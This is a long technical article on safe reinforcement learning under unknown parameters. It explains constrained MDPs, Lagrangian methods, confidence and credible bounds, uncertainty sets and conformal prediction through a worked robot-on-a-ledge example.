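# Safe Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty: Meeting Constraints and Verifying Them with Confidence Bounds

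## Safety constraints, unknown parameters and what a confidence level means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to end. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list games, robotics, data center cooling, finance and healthcare among the applications of reinforcement learning.

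In safe reinforcement learning, an agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of damage below a stated limit. Whether a policy respects that limit usually depends on parameters, which are fixed quantities in the environment that nobody knows exactly, such as how often a surface makes a robot slip. Designers have to estimate these parameters from data, and the estimates may be wrong.

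Whether a policy meets a safety constraint can depend on a single unknown parameter. Suppose a robot has to carry a package across a site by one of two routes. The short route includes five steps along a ledge, and at each of them the robot has an unknown probability θ of slipping and falling, which ends the episode. The long route has no ledge and no risk of a fall, but it takes longer and so earns less reward. The operator will accept a fall in at most 5% of episodes.

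If slips at different steps are independent, the robot falls from the ledge with probability 1 − (1 − θ)⁵. This is 4.9% for θ = 0.01, just inside the limit, and 9.6% for θ = 0.02, almost double it. The fall probability reaches the limit at about θ = 0.0102, so θ = 0.01 leaves a margin of only about two slips per 10,000 steps.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost: a number that records harm and that the designer keeps separate from the reward. Writing J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is to

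maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. Many versions also discount later rewards and costs, so that harm late in an episode weighs less than harm at the start, which a designer concerned with safety may not want.

On the ledge, a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Since a fall ends the episode, each episode costs either 0 or 1, and the expected cost equals the violation rate, the probability that an episode breaks the constraint. The operator's limit is therefore d = 0.05. If the robot could fall more than once in an episode, the expected cost could exceed the violation rate.

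A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for each fall from the reward and use an ordinary algorithm. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns against relying on this. With a penalty of 100 for a collision, an agent may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere, or if its value estimates are poor in situations it has rarely met. The designer also cannot translate "at most 5%" into a penalty without already knowing θ. In the ledge example, suppose the short route earns one unit more reward than the long one before any penalty. A penalty K then keeps the robot off the ledge only if K times the probability of a fall exceeds 1, which means K must be above 10.4 if θ = 0.02 and above 20.4 if θ = 0.01.

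### Adjusting the penalty: the Lagrangian method

The most widely used way of solving a CMDP keeps the penalty but lets training set its size. The method replaces the constrained problem with a single objective,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that cannot fall below zero. Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, exactly as if the reward at each step were the original reward minus λ times the cost. Then it measures the cost of the new policy and moves the multiplier:

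λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. Costs above the limit push λ up, and costs below it let λ come down. Bista describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. Part of the method's appeal, as Wachi and colleagues point out, is that expected costs add up over an episode in the same way as expected rewards, so almost any existing algorithm can handle the combined objective.

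Theory gives good reason to expect this to work. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Paternain and colleagues that CMDPs have a zero duality gap, which means that the best reward achievable under the constraint equals the value reached by optimizing over policies and multipliers together. The paper uses this result to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, but only in the limit of infinite data.

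With finite data and a moving multiplier, things are less tidy. Take the ledge with θ = 0.02 and the short route again worth one extra unit of reward. As long as λ is below 10.4, the ledge is the better choice, the robot falls in 9.6% of episodes, and λ rises. Once λ passes 10.4 the long route is better, the cost drops to zero, and λ sinks until the robot is back on the ledge. The CMDP does have a solution here, a policy that picks the ledge at random in 52% of episodes and so falls in exactly 5% of them, but no single value of λ singles it out. (An operator who objects to a 9.6% risk on any one run would rule out such mixtures. From here on the robot commits to one route.)

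Neural-network policies change more gradually than this, but they also oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced constraint violations during training to oscillation and overshoot in the multiplier. The standard update responds only to the accumulated excess cost, and so responds late. They added a term for the current excess and one for its rate of change, as in industrial controllers, and reported steadier training.

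Later comparisons have been less encouraging. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this controller and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of update on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs for each setting, and found that neither was consistently better. On a goal-reaching task with a cost limit of 10, the standard update finished with an average cost of 9.06 and the controller with 27.47. On a button-pressing task with a limit of 25, the controller did better, finishing at 24.85 while the standard update finished slightly over the limit at 26.73. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a controller that estimates disturbances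 and compensates for them, and that includes both earlier updates as special cases, but it has so far been validated only in simulation. A Lagrangian method is best regarded as a way to find a promising policy, and separate evidence is needed to show that the policy meets its limit.

### Which harm to limit, and when

The CMDP limits the average cost, which can be low even when the policy is harmful. If 999 episodes in 1,000 are harmless and one ends in an accident with a cost of 100, the average cost is 0.1 per episode, a tenth of a budget of 1. The table shows how this policy fares under four common forms of constraint.

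| Form of constraint | Requirement | Verdict on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average cost per episode at most 1 | Passes: 0.1 |
| Violation rate | Harm of any size in at most 5% of episodes | Passes: 0.1% |
| Tail average | Average cost over the worst 1% of episodes at most 1 | Fails: 10 |
| No violation at any step | Zero cost at every step, with probability 1 | Fails |

A limit on the violation rate is therefore not enough by itself. It counts bad episodes regardless of how severe they are, so a designer has to set a much smaller tolerance for catastrophic harm. The tail average (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) does reflect severity, but whether a policy passes can depend on the tail chosen. Over the worst 10% of episodes, the same policy averages exactly 1 and passes.

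Actual training runs show similar gaps between the average and the tail. *Saute RL* reports costs for a simulated car driving to a goal while avoiding hazards. With constrained policy optimization, a method that limits expected cost, the average during training was 16.75 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more and one in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more. A method that targets the average cost of the worst episodes reduced the mean to 1.02, but one episode in a hundred still had a cost of at least 39.

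The gap can remain even when the CMDP is solved perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses between "left", which adds one unit each of reward and damage, and "right", which ends the accumulation of both. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the optimal policy chooses left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6 and the average damage is 5, but a third of all episodes exceed 5 and more than one in eight exceed 10. A policy that chooses left five times and then right has the same average reward and never exceeds the limit.

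For many robots, the natural requirement is a cap on the violation rate. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) give the example of keeping the probability of a collision during an episode below a threshold, and they stress that this is not equivalent to limiting expected cumulative cost. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number at 0.05 guarantees a violation rate of at most 5%. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because it also rejects acceptable policies. For example, a policy that takes the robot into a forbidden zone in one episode out of 100, for 20 steps, has a violation rate of only 1%, but the cap would reject it because its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2.

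Requirements that must hold with probability 1 are the strictest, and Wachi and colleagues note that they usually reduce reward. On the ledge, such a requirement rules out the short route if θ is above zero, however small it is. θ has to be estimated because the operator tolerates some falls.

A constraint must also specify when it starts to apply. Many algorithms aim to satisfy it only after training has converged, which is reasonable if all the falls during training happen in a simulator. Others aim to satisfy it throughout training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) requires the policy used in every learning episode to keep its expected cost within the limit under the true, unknown dynamics. According to the paper, this is impossible without prior knowledge, because no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about the environment. The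 robot has such knowledge about the long route but not about the ledge. With a 5% limit, training that meets the constraint throughout can still include around 50 falls in 1,000 episodes.

### Two kinds of uncertainty and two numbers

Whether the robot will slip when it steps onto the ledge is uncertain because the environment is random. This aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data there is, so even an engineer who knew θ to ten decimal places could not predict whether the robot will slip on the next step. The value of θ is also uncertain, but this uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate.

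In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 72 papers, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) made a related distinction. Their "domain risk" is the chance of a bad outcome that an action carries because its result is random. Their "exploration risk" comes from actions the agent has not tried enough, and they describe it as the only type of risk that changes, since enough knowledge can remove it. For example, if a hole stays in one place and the environment has no randomness, an agent that has learned where the hole is can avoid it every time. The robot can learn whether to go to the slippery ledge, but learning doesn't make the ledge less slippery.

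Random slips average out over many episodes, but an error about θ does not, because θ is the same in every episode. At θ = 0.01, the expected number of falls in 1,000 crossings is about 49, and the actual count will probably be fairly close to that. If the true value is 0.02 instead, the robot falls about 96 times in every 1,000 crossings and breaks the operator's limit for as long as it uses the ledge.

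A testable requirement therefore needs two numbers. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, write them as separate conditions: the policy must satisfy the safety property with at least a required probability, and this must be established with at least a required confidence. The probability deals with aleatoric uncertainty and the confidence with epistemic uncertainty. For the ledge, the operator might ask for a fall in at most 5% of episodes, established with 95% confidence. The tolerated violation rate of 5% is a share of episodes and is unrelated to the 5% left over by the confidence level, which concerns how often the data mislead. The operator could raise the confidence to 99.9% and keep the same limit on falls, which would require more data but not a safer robot.

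### What 95% confidence means

A confidence level describes a procedure, such as a formula that turns trial data into an upper confidence bound on θ, a number meant to lie above the true value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) uses the definition from Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced the idea in the 1930s. Under this definition, a 95% procedure produces intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. If 1,000 teams independently test the same ledge and apply the same valid 95% procedure, about 950 or more will get a bound above the true θ. The rest will get a bound that is too low, and no team can tell from the confidence level which group it is in.

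A 95% confidence level describes how often a procedure produces correct bounds, not the probability that θ lies below one computed bound. Morey and colleagues call confusing the two the fundamental confidence fallacy, and they refute it with a deliberately poor procedure. To estimate the average of some continuous quantity, take two measurements. If the first is larger than the second, report an interval that contains every number; otherwise report an empty interval. Half of all such intervals contain the true average, so this is a valid 50% procedure. But anyone who sees the reported interval knows for certain whether it contains the average, so 50% is not the probability that this interval is correct. Practical bounds are much better than this one, but their confidence level also describes the procedure rather than any single result.

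Even people with training often misread confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers, in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. They found that participants often read a confidence interval as a range that contains the true value with a given probability, or as a prediction of future results.

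According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the 95% is how often such intervals would contain the truth if all the assumptions behind the computation were correct. For the ledge, those assumptions might include that slips are independent and the surface stays the same. If rain changes the surface after the trial, the 95% no longer applies.

Bayesian statistics allows statements of the form "given these data, the violation rate is below 5% with probability 95%", but it requires a prior distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values before any data arrive. The analyst updates the prior with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. A range that holds 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% credible interval. Suppose the robot completes 20 ledge episodes without a fall. An analyst whose prior treats all violation rates as equally likely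 now gives a probability of 66% that the rate is within the 5% limit. A colleague whose prior adds the equivalent of 20 earlier episodes without a fall, perhaps from a similar site, gives 88%, and both calculations are correct.

The choice between a confidence procedure and a credible statement depends on which kind of error a safety case should guard against. A confidence procedure needs no prior, and its error rate holds for every possible θ, but it does not give the probability that this particular robot is safe. A credible statement gives that probability and can use engineering knowledge, but an optimistic prior can make a dangerous policy look acceptable. Authors sometimes conflate the two. Belzner and Wirsing define their confidence requirement as a cap on the rate of wrong verdicts, then compute it as a posterior probability under a uniform prior. A posterior probability of 95% does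 not by itself guarantee that at most 5% of verdicts will be wrong.

A Bayesian analyst can also average over θ to get a single probability that the next episode ends in a fall. This average discards too much information for checking a safety limit. If θ is 0.002 with probability 70% and 0.02 with probability 30%, the average probability of a fall is 3.6%, well within the operator's limit. But there is still a 30% chance that the robot falls in 9.6% of its episodes for as long as it works there.

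To meet the requirement in its confidence form, the operator needs data from which a valid 95% procedure gives an upper bound on θ of no more than about 0.0102. A short trial is not enough. Suppose the robot takes 100 trial steps on the ledge and slips once, which suggests that θ = 0.01 and the policy is just inside the limit. Exactly one slip occurs in 37% of such trials when θ is 0.01, but also in 27% when θ is 0.02. At θ = 0.02 the risk is almost twice the limit, yet 40% of trials of this length would show one slip or none.

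## Turning data into a set of plausible parameters

After one slip in 100 trial steps, a planner that treats the estimate θ = 0.01 as exact will send the robot along the ledge. To avoid this mistake, the planner can use an uncertainty set, which contains every parameter value that the data have not ruled out at a stated confidence level. For the ledge, the set is an interval, and only its upper end matters for safety. Larger problems need many intervals, a region in a space of several parameters, or a band around an unknown function.

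### Bounds from counts

The simplest bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If n independent observations lie between 0 and 1, share the mean θ and have the observed average θ̂, then with confidence 1 − δ

θ ≤ θ̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For one slip in 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.122 and the upper bound is 0.132. The inequality requires only independence and a known range, so it also works for costs that take many values. But the margin has to be wide enough for a quantity as variable as a fair coin flip, so it is wider than necessary for a rare slip, which varies much less.

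The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the full distribution of the count. For k slips in n steps, the upper bound θ_U is the solution of

Σ C(n, i) θ_U^i (1 − θ_U)^(n−i) = δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

At θ_U, a trial would show k slips or fewer with a probability of only δ. Larger values make so few slips even less likely, so the procedure excludes them. For the ledge the equation is (1 − θ_U)^100 + 100 θ_U (1 − θ_U)^99 = 0.05, and its solution is θ_U ≈ 0.047. A robot with that slip probability falls in 21% of its episodes, four times the limit. (A two-sided 95% interval spends half of δ on the lower end, which pushes the upper end to 0.054.)

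The table shows 95% upper bounds for three trials with the same estimate, and the fall probability per episode that each bound implies.

| Slips | Clopper–Pearson bound | Fall probability | Hoeffding bound | Fall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 steps | 0.047 | 21% | 0.132 | 51% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.017 | 8.2% | 0.049 | 22% |
| 100 in 10,000 | 0.012 | 5.8% | 0.022 | 11% |

Even 10,000 steps are too few to certify the ledge as safe. If θ really is 0.01, it is so close to the limit that the operator needs roughly 630,000 trial steps to have an even chance of a Clopper–Pearson bound below 0.0102. The operator could certify a safer ledge with far fewer steps, either 293 without a slip or 463 with one. With Hoeffding's inequality, the operator would need about 14,400 steps without a slip.

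Both bounds fail when the observations are not independent. Suppose θ for the ledge is 0 on dry days and 0.4 on wet days, and one day in ten is wet, so θ averages 0.04 over all days. A team that takes all 100 steps on one day will usually pick a dry day, see no slips and report an upper bound of 0.030. Its 95% bound will therefore be below 0.04 in at least nine trials out of ten.

The formulas also assume that the team fixes n in advance. If the team recomputes the bound after every step and stops at the first favorable result, its error rate will exceed δ. Confidence sequences solve this problem because they are bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to decision models.

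### Many transition probabilities at once

A model with |S| states and |A| actions has up to |S|²|A| transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Computing a 95% interval for each probability does not give a 95% confidence set for the whole model, because with 200 intervals, several will probably exclude the true value.

The standard remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of m intervals misses its true value with probability at most δ/m, all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, whether or not the errors are independent. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) describe the usual construction in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*. It gives every transition a Clopper–Pearson interval with an error allowance of δ/(|S|²|A|), and uses the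 interval from 0 to 1 for any transition from a state-action pair that nobody has tried.

With 10 states and two actions, there are 200 possible transitions, so δ = 0.05 gives each an allowance of 0.00025. If the ledge slip were one of these transitions, the same trial of 100 steps would give an upper bound of 0.10 instead of 0.047, and the fall probability would rise from 21% to 42%. These increases are moderate for an allowance 200 times smaller, because the width of an interval grows only slowly as the allowance shrinks.

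HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, use a different interval for each entry. With p̂ for the observed frequency, δ_P for the allowance per entry and L = ln(4/δ_P), the margin on each side is the smaller of

√(2p̂(1 − p̂)L/n) + 2L/(3n) and √(L/(2n)).

The first expression is a form of Bernstein's inequality, which gives a narrower margin when the transition is rare, and the second is Hoeffding's inequality. This form of Bernstein's inequality is too narrow for transitions that never occur in the data, which matters for safety because accidents are often transitions that nobody has yet seen. The upper limit for an unseen transition is 2L/(3n), but a transition with about that probability stays unseen in n samples with probability (δ_P/4)^(2/3), which exceeds δ_P whenever δ_P is below 1/16. The Maurer and Pontil inequality that the paper cites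 avoids this problem because its final term is larger, about 7L/(3n). The Clopper–Pearson interval also avoids it.

### How much data the worst case demands

An interval shows how much a given data set has established. Sample-complexity theory addresses the planning question of how many samples will suffice for any model of a given size. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues analyze a learner that can sample every state-action pair n times from a simulator. One of their lemmas bounds the error in the reward and cost of every policy, provided that

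n ≥ 2592 · |S|² · H² · ln(4/δ_P),

where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 10 states, a horizon of 10 and δ_P = 0.05, this comes to about 114 million samples per pair.

That figure doesn't give 95% confidence, because δ_P is the error probability allowed for a single transition probability. The lemma's conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − 3|S|²|A|Hδ_P. With two actions this bound is −299, so the lemma guarantees nothing. For an overall error probability δ with N constraints, the paper's main theorem sets δ_P = δ/(12(N + 2)|S|²|A|H). With one constraint and δ = 0.05, δ_P is about 7 in 10 million, and the requirement rises to 403 million samples per pair, or 8 billion for all 20 pairs.

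The lemma's error bound, √(32|S|H³/n), is also missing a factor of ln(4/δ_P) under the root that the proof of the main theorem includes. With that factor, 403 million samples per pair correspond to an accuracy of about 0.22 in reward and cost, which is more than four times the ledge's cost limit of 0.05.

The requirement is so large because it covers every 10-state model and every policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the analysis can follow the optimal policy backward from the last step, and the requirement per pair does not grow with the number of states. That argument fails when there is a constraint on total cost, so the 2020 proof has to hold for all policies at once, which adds a factor of |S|. Increasing the number of constraints from one to 100 raises the 403 million by only 23%.

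Later work removed the additional factor of |S|. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, did so for learners with a simulator. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, extended the result to learners that have to collect their data by running episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

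- |S||A|H³/ε² episodes if the final policy may exceed the cost limit by ε, and
- |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes if it may not exceed the limit at all.

Here ζ is the gap between the cost limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. The first rate matches the best possible rate for problems without constraints. The 2020 paper's method for learning from episodes needs |S|²|A|H²/ε². The first rate is lower than this only when there are more states than steps, and the two are equal at 10 states and a horizon of 10. The newer analysis allows transition probabilities to change from step to step, which accounts for its additional factor of H. For problems in which a few features determine the transitions, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) gives rates that depend on the number of features instead of the number of states.

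Strict compliance still requires a lot of data. On the ledge, the long route has no risk of a fall, so ζ equals the limit of 0.05. With a horizon of 10, the two rates differ by a factor of H²/ζ², or 40,000. These formulas show how data needs grow with the size of a problem, but they are poor guides to how large a real trial should be. For a particular robot, intervals computed from its own data are usually far more informative.

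### Sharing parameters between transitions

The ledge has one unknown parameter only because the robot's designers assume that all five steps are equally slippery. Without that assumption, it has five. If the 100 trial steps are spread evenly, each position has 20 trials and an error allowance of 0.01. The upper bound on the slip probability is then 0.21 at each of the four positions without a slip and 0.29 at the position with one. Together, these bounds allow a fall probability of up to 72%, compared with 21% from the same data when the five positions share θ.

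When transitions have exactly the same probability, the analyst can add up their counts and compute a single interval for all of them. This technique, called parameter tying, helps because each interval uses more data and the error allowance is divided among fewer intervals.

Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to transitions that depend on the same parameters in different ways. In one of their examples, a rover on Mars communicates through two unreliable channels, and the probability that communication succeeds at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and vary with position, while the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown. An interval from l to u for the success probability at one position restricts the parameters to the strip l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u. If all the intervals are correct, the true pair lies in every strip, so the uncertainty set is the region where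 the strips overlap. Data from one position can therefore tighten the bounds at another, even one the rover has never visited.

Using shared parameters can narrow the bounds considerably. The smallest version of the rover benchmark has 191,868 states and about a million transitions, but only six unknown parameters. After 100,000 simulated runs, at 99.9% confidence, intervals with simple tying placed the optimal policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.80. Using the shared parameters narrowed this to between 0.49 and 0.52. The result also depends on how the analyst simplifies the region for computation. On another benchmark, enclosing the region in a box that bounds each parameter separately widened the range of possible values from 38–49 to 17–5,422, because the box discarded information about combinations of parameters.

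All of this requires the assumed relationship to be true. Suppose four of the ledge positions have a slip probability of 0.002, but the fifth is icy and has a slip probability of 0.05. The robot then falls in 5.8% of episodes, which is over the limit. A team that takes 1,000 trial steps on the first four positions and sees two slips will compute a pooled upper bound of 0.0063 and certify a fall probability of at most 3.1%. More data from the same four positions would strengthen the wrong conclusion. If the team had tested all five positions equally often, the pooled average would have given nearly the right fall probability, so wrongly assuming that the positions share one slip probability does the most harm when the data come mainly from the safer ones.

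If no parameter value satisfies all the intervals, the uncertainty set is empty, and either the data are unusual or the assumed structure is wrong. When the structure is correct, this happens with probability at most δ. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend treating an empty set as evidence against the model and going back to the original intervals.

However, this check can miss a false tie, because their method pools the counts of supposedly identical transitions before it computes any intervals, which averages out any conflict among them. On the ledge, the set would never be empty. To test the tie, the team has to compute a separate interval for each position and look for a value common to all of them. With 1,000 trials per position and slips at the expected rates, the intervals for the first four positions end at about 0.009 and the interval for the fifth starts at about 0.034, which reveals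 that the tie is false. With 20 trials per position, the intervals would be so wide that they would almost certainly overlap, and that overlap would not be evidence that the tie is correct.

### Bands for continuous dynamics

Counting doesn't work when states are continuous, because a robot never returns to exactly the same position and speed. The unknown is then a function f* that maps the current state and action to the next state, apart from noise. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such functions. Its kernel, a formula chosen by the designer, specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. Conditioning the Gaussian process on the data gives a posterior mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z) for every input z. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

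The uncertainty set is the band μ(z) ± βσ(z). Vignola and colleagues use

β_n(δ) = B + √(2(γ_nT + 1 + ln(d_x/δ)))

after n episodes of T steps each, where d_x is the number of state coordinates. The information gain γ_nT measures how much nT observations can reveal about the function at most. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness relative to the kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains f* at all inputs and in all episodes. For B = 1, γ_nT = 10, one coordinate and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.3, so the band is three times as wide as the customary two standard deviations.

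The guarantee assumes independent Gaussian noise of known size, a suitable kernel and a valid B. The assumption about B is usually the weakest, because B describes the function the agent is trying to learn. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that setting B too high makes the agent overly cautious, while setting it too low can lead to unsafe exploration.

Much of the evidence comes from SafeOpt, a method that tunes a system by trying only settings that a Gaussian-process band marks as safe. Users often replace the theoretical β with a convenient constant. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested such shortcuts on random functions whose norm was known to be 10, and found that the functions could leave the band and that SafeOpt then tried unsafe settings. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that such methods cannot currently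 ensure safety in practice while they rely on a numerical bound on the norm.

One response is to estimate B from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) derives an estimate that exceeds the true norm with a stated probability, assuming that the true function and a set of randomly generated ones come from the same probability space. This assumption is also hard to check, though perhaps easier to defend than an assumed value of B. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) avoids the need for B by adjusting the width of the band according to observed errors.

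### Neural-network ensembles

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, which rules it out for many robots. The common substitute is an ensemble of several neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Where their predictions differ widely, the designer assumes that epistemic uncertainty is high. The uncertainty set is then the collection of networks, or a band around their average prediction whose width depends on how much the predictions differ.

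Vignola and colleagues used five networks to control a small race car, after initial training on 25,000 recorded transitions. They required the policy to meet its cost limit under all five, and the car stayed within the limit throughout learning. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. They call the five-network version an empirical heuristic and state that their theorems for Gaussian processes do not apply to it.

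Even in the ideal case where the five networks' predictions and the true value are independent draws from the same distribution, the true value would exceed all five predictions with probability 1/6, because each of the six values is equally likely to be the largest. Reducing this probability to 5% would require 19 networks.

In practice, the situation is worse because the networks learn from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. Where there are no data, all five may extrapolate the same way, and their agreement will look like certainty. An ensemble can help a designer find a cautious policy, but its spread has no confidence level until someone compares it with fresh data.

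### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes that comparison systematically. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version in which the analyst trains any predictive model f̂ and then measures its errors on n calibration cases not used in training. Let q̂ be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval f̂(x) ± q̂ then contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, q̂ is the 901st smallest error.

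The proof applies the ranking argument from the ensemble calculation to measured errors. It works for any model and any kind of noise, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive states in an episode violate this condition because each depends on the one before.

Ma and colleagues therefore treat whole runs as the exchangeable units and compare two ways of covering every step of a run. The first computes an interval for each step and combines the intervals with a union bound. For 50 steps and α = 0.1, each interval may miss with probability at most 0.002, which requires at least 499 calibration runs. The second gives each run a single score, its largest weighted error at any step, and calibrates that score directly. The second method should be tighter in theory, but in most of their experiments the two gave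 almost the same result, and on a simulated two-dimensional drone the union bound did better.

A conformal interval covers the next outcome rather than the parameter θ. On the ledge, each step ends in either "slip" or "no slip". If θ is 0.02, the prediction "no slip" is correct in 98% of steps and meets a 95% requirement, even though the robot's risk per episode is almost twice the limit. Conformal prediction is more useful when the model predicts a continuous quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, and an interval that stays clear of the obstacle indicates a safe step.

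The coverage is also an average over all cases. If 95% of runs take place on dry ground and 5% on ice, intervals that are always right on dry ground and always wrong on ice satisfy a 95% guarantee. Ma and colleagues' main safety theorem assumes coverage for every fixed starting state, which the standard method doesn't guarantee. A designer can reduce this gap by calibrating separately for dry and icy starts, if there are enough icy runs.

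## Why uncertainty is often largest where the danger is greatest

The width of an uncertainty set depends on where the data come from, and a learning agent rarely collects data evenly. Uncertainty tends to be greatest in dangerous states for four reasons. Cautious agents seldom visit those states, small model errors accumulate over an episode, outcomes near a hazard may vary more, and training favors actions whose cost the agent has underestimated.

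### Cautious agents learn little about danger

Suppose the robot takes the ledge in only one of every 100 episodes and the long route in the rest. After 1,000 episodes it has crossed the ledge ten times, which gives 50 ledge steps. Even if it never slipped, the 95% upper bound on θ is 5.8% per step, or 26% per episode, five times the operator's limit. A robot that took the ledge every time without slipping would have 5,000 steps and a bound of 0.3% per episode.

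A confidence interval generally shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so halving its width takes four times as many visits. If the robot never slips, the upper bound falls faster, to roughly 3/n after n visits. At the current rate of visits, the 293 slip-free steps needed to certify the ledge would take 5,900 episodes. A planner that acts on the 26% bound will stop using the ledge, so the bound will never change.

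Accidents also limit the data by ending crossings early. On a wet day with θ = 0.4, the robot takes the first ledge step in every crossing but reaches the fifth in only 13% of them, so the far end of a dangerous path gets the least data.

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) shows how an agent can get stuck this way. The agent has to cross a bridge on a 20-by-20 grid, where 4% of moves go in a random wrong direction. It keeps a posterior distribution over the transition probabilities and considers only actions whose estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state within two steps is below a set maximum. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

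When the maximum allowed risk is 1% and the agent has no prior knowledge, every action near a hazard looks too risky. The agent picks one at random, and if that action does not bring it closer to the hazard, the action now has the lowest estimated risk. The agent then repeats it on every later visit. In one run, it kept choosing "stay" in the same square until it slipped out.

These agents crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in 500 episodes. Over 1,500 episodes they averaged 506 crossings and 418 failures, a failure rate of 28%. Raising the maximum risk to 33% reduced the failure rate to 11% over 500 episodes, probably because the agents tried enough actions to learn which were safe. A little prior knowledge helped far more. With the 1% maximum and a rough prior that overstated the chance of slipping, agents averaged 385 crossings and only 0.5 failures in 500 episodes. An accurate prior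 led to 14 failures because it let the agents walk beside the hazard.

Mitta and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing safety during learning may mean leaving some states unexplored. Collecting the missing data safely requires methods designed for that purpose.

### Model errors accumulate over an episode

A planner has to predict several steps ahead, and the model can be wrong at every step. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, limits the total error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

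|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The bound is stated for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, but it applies equally to costs. V is the true total discounted cost of a policy, V̂ is the model's prediction, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in the cost of a single step, and ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that count. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of this horizon.

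Suppose a model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, so that ε_T = 0.02, but gets the one-step costs exactly right. At an effective horizon of 10, the error in its predicted total cost is at most 0.9, out of a largest possible total cost of 10. At a horizon of 100, the bound is 99 out of 100, so it rules out almost nothing.

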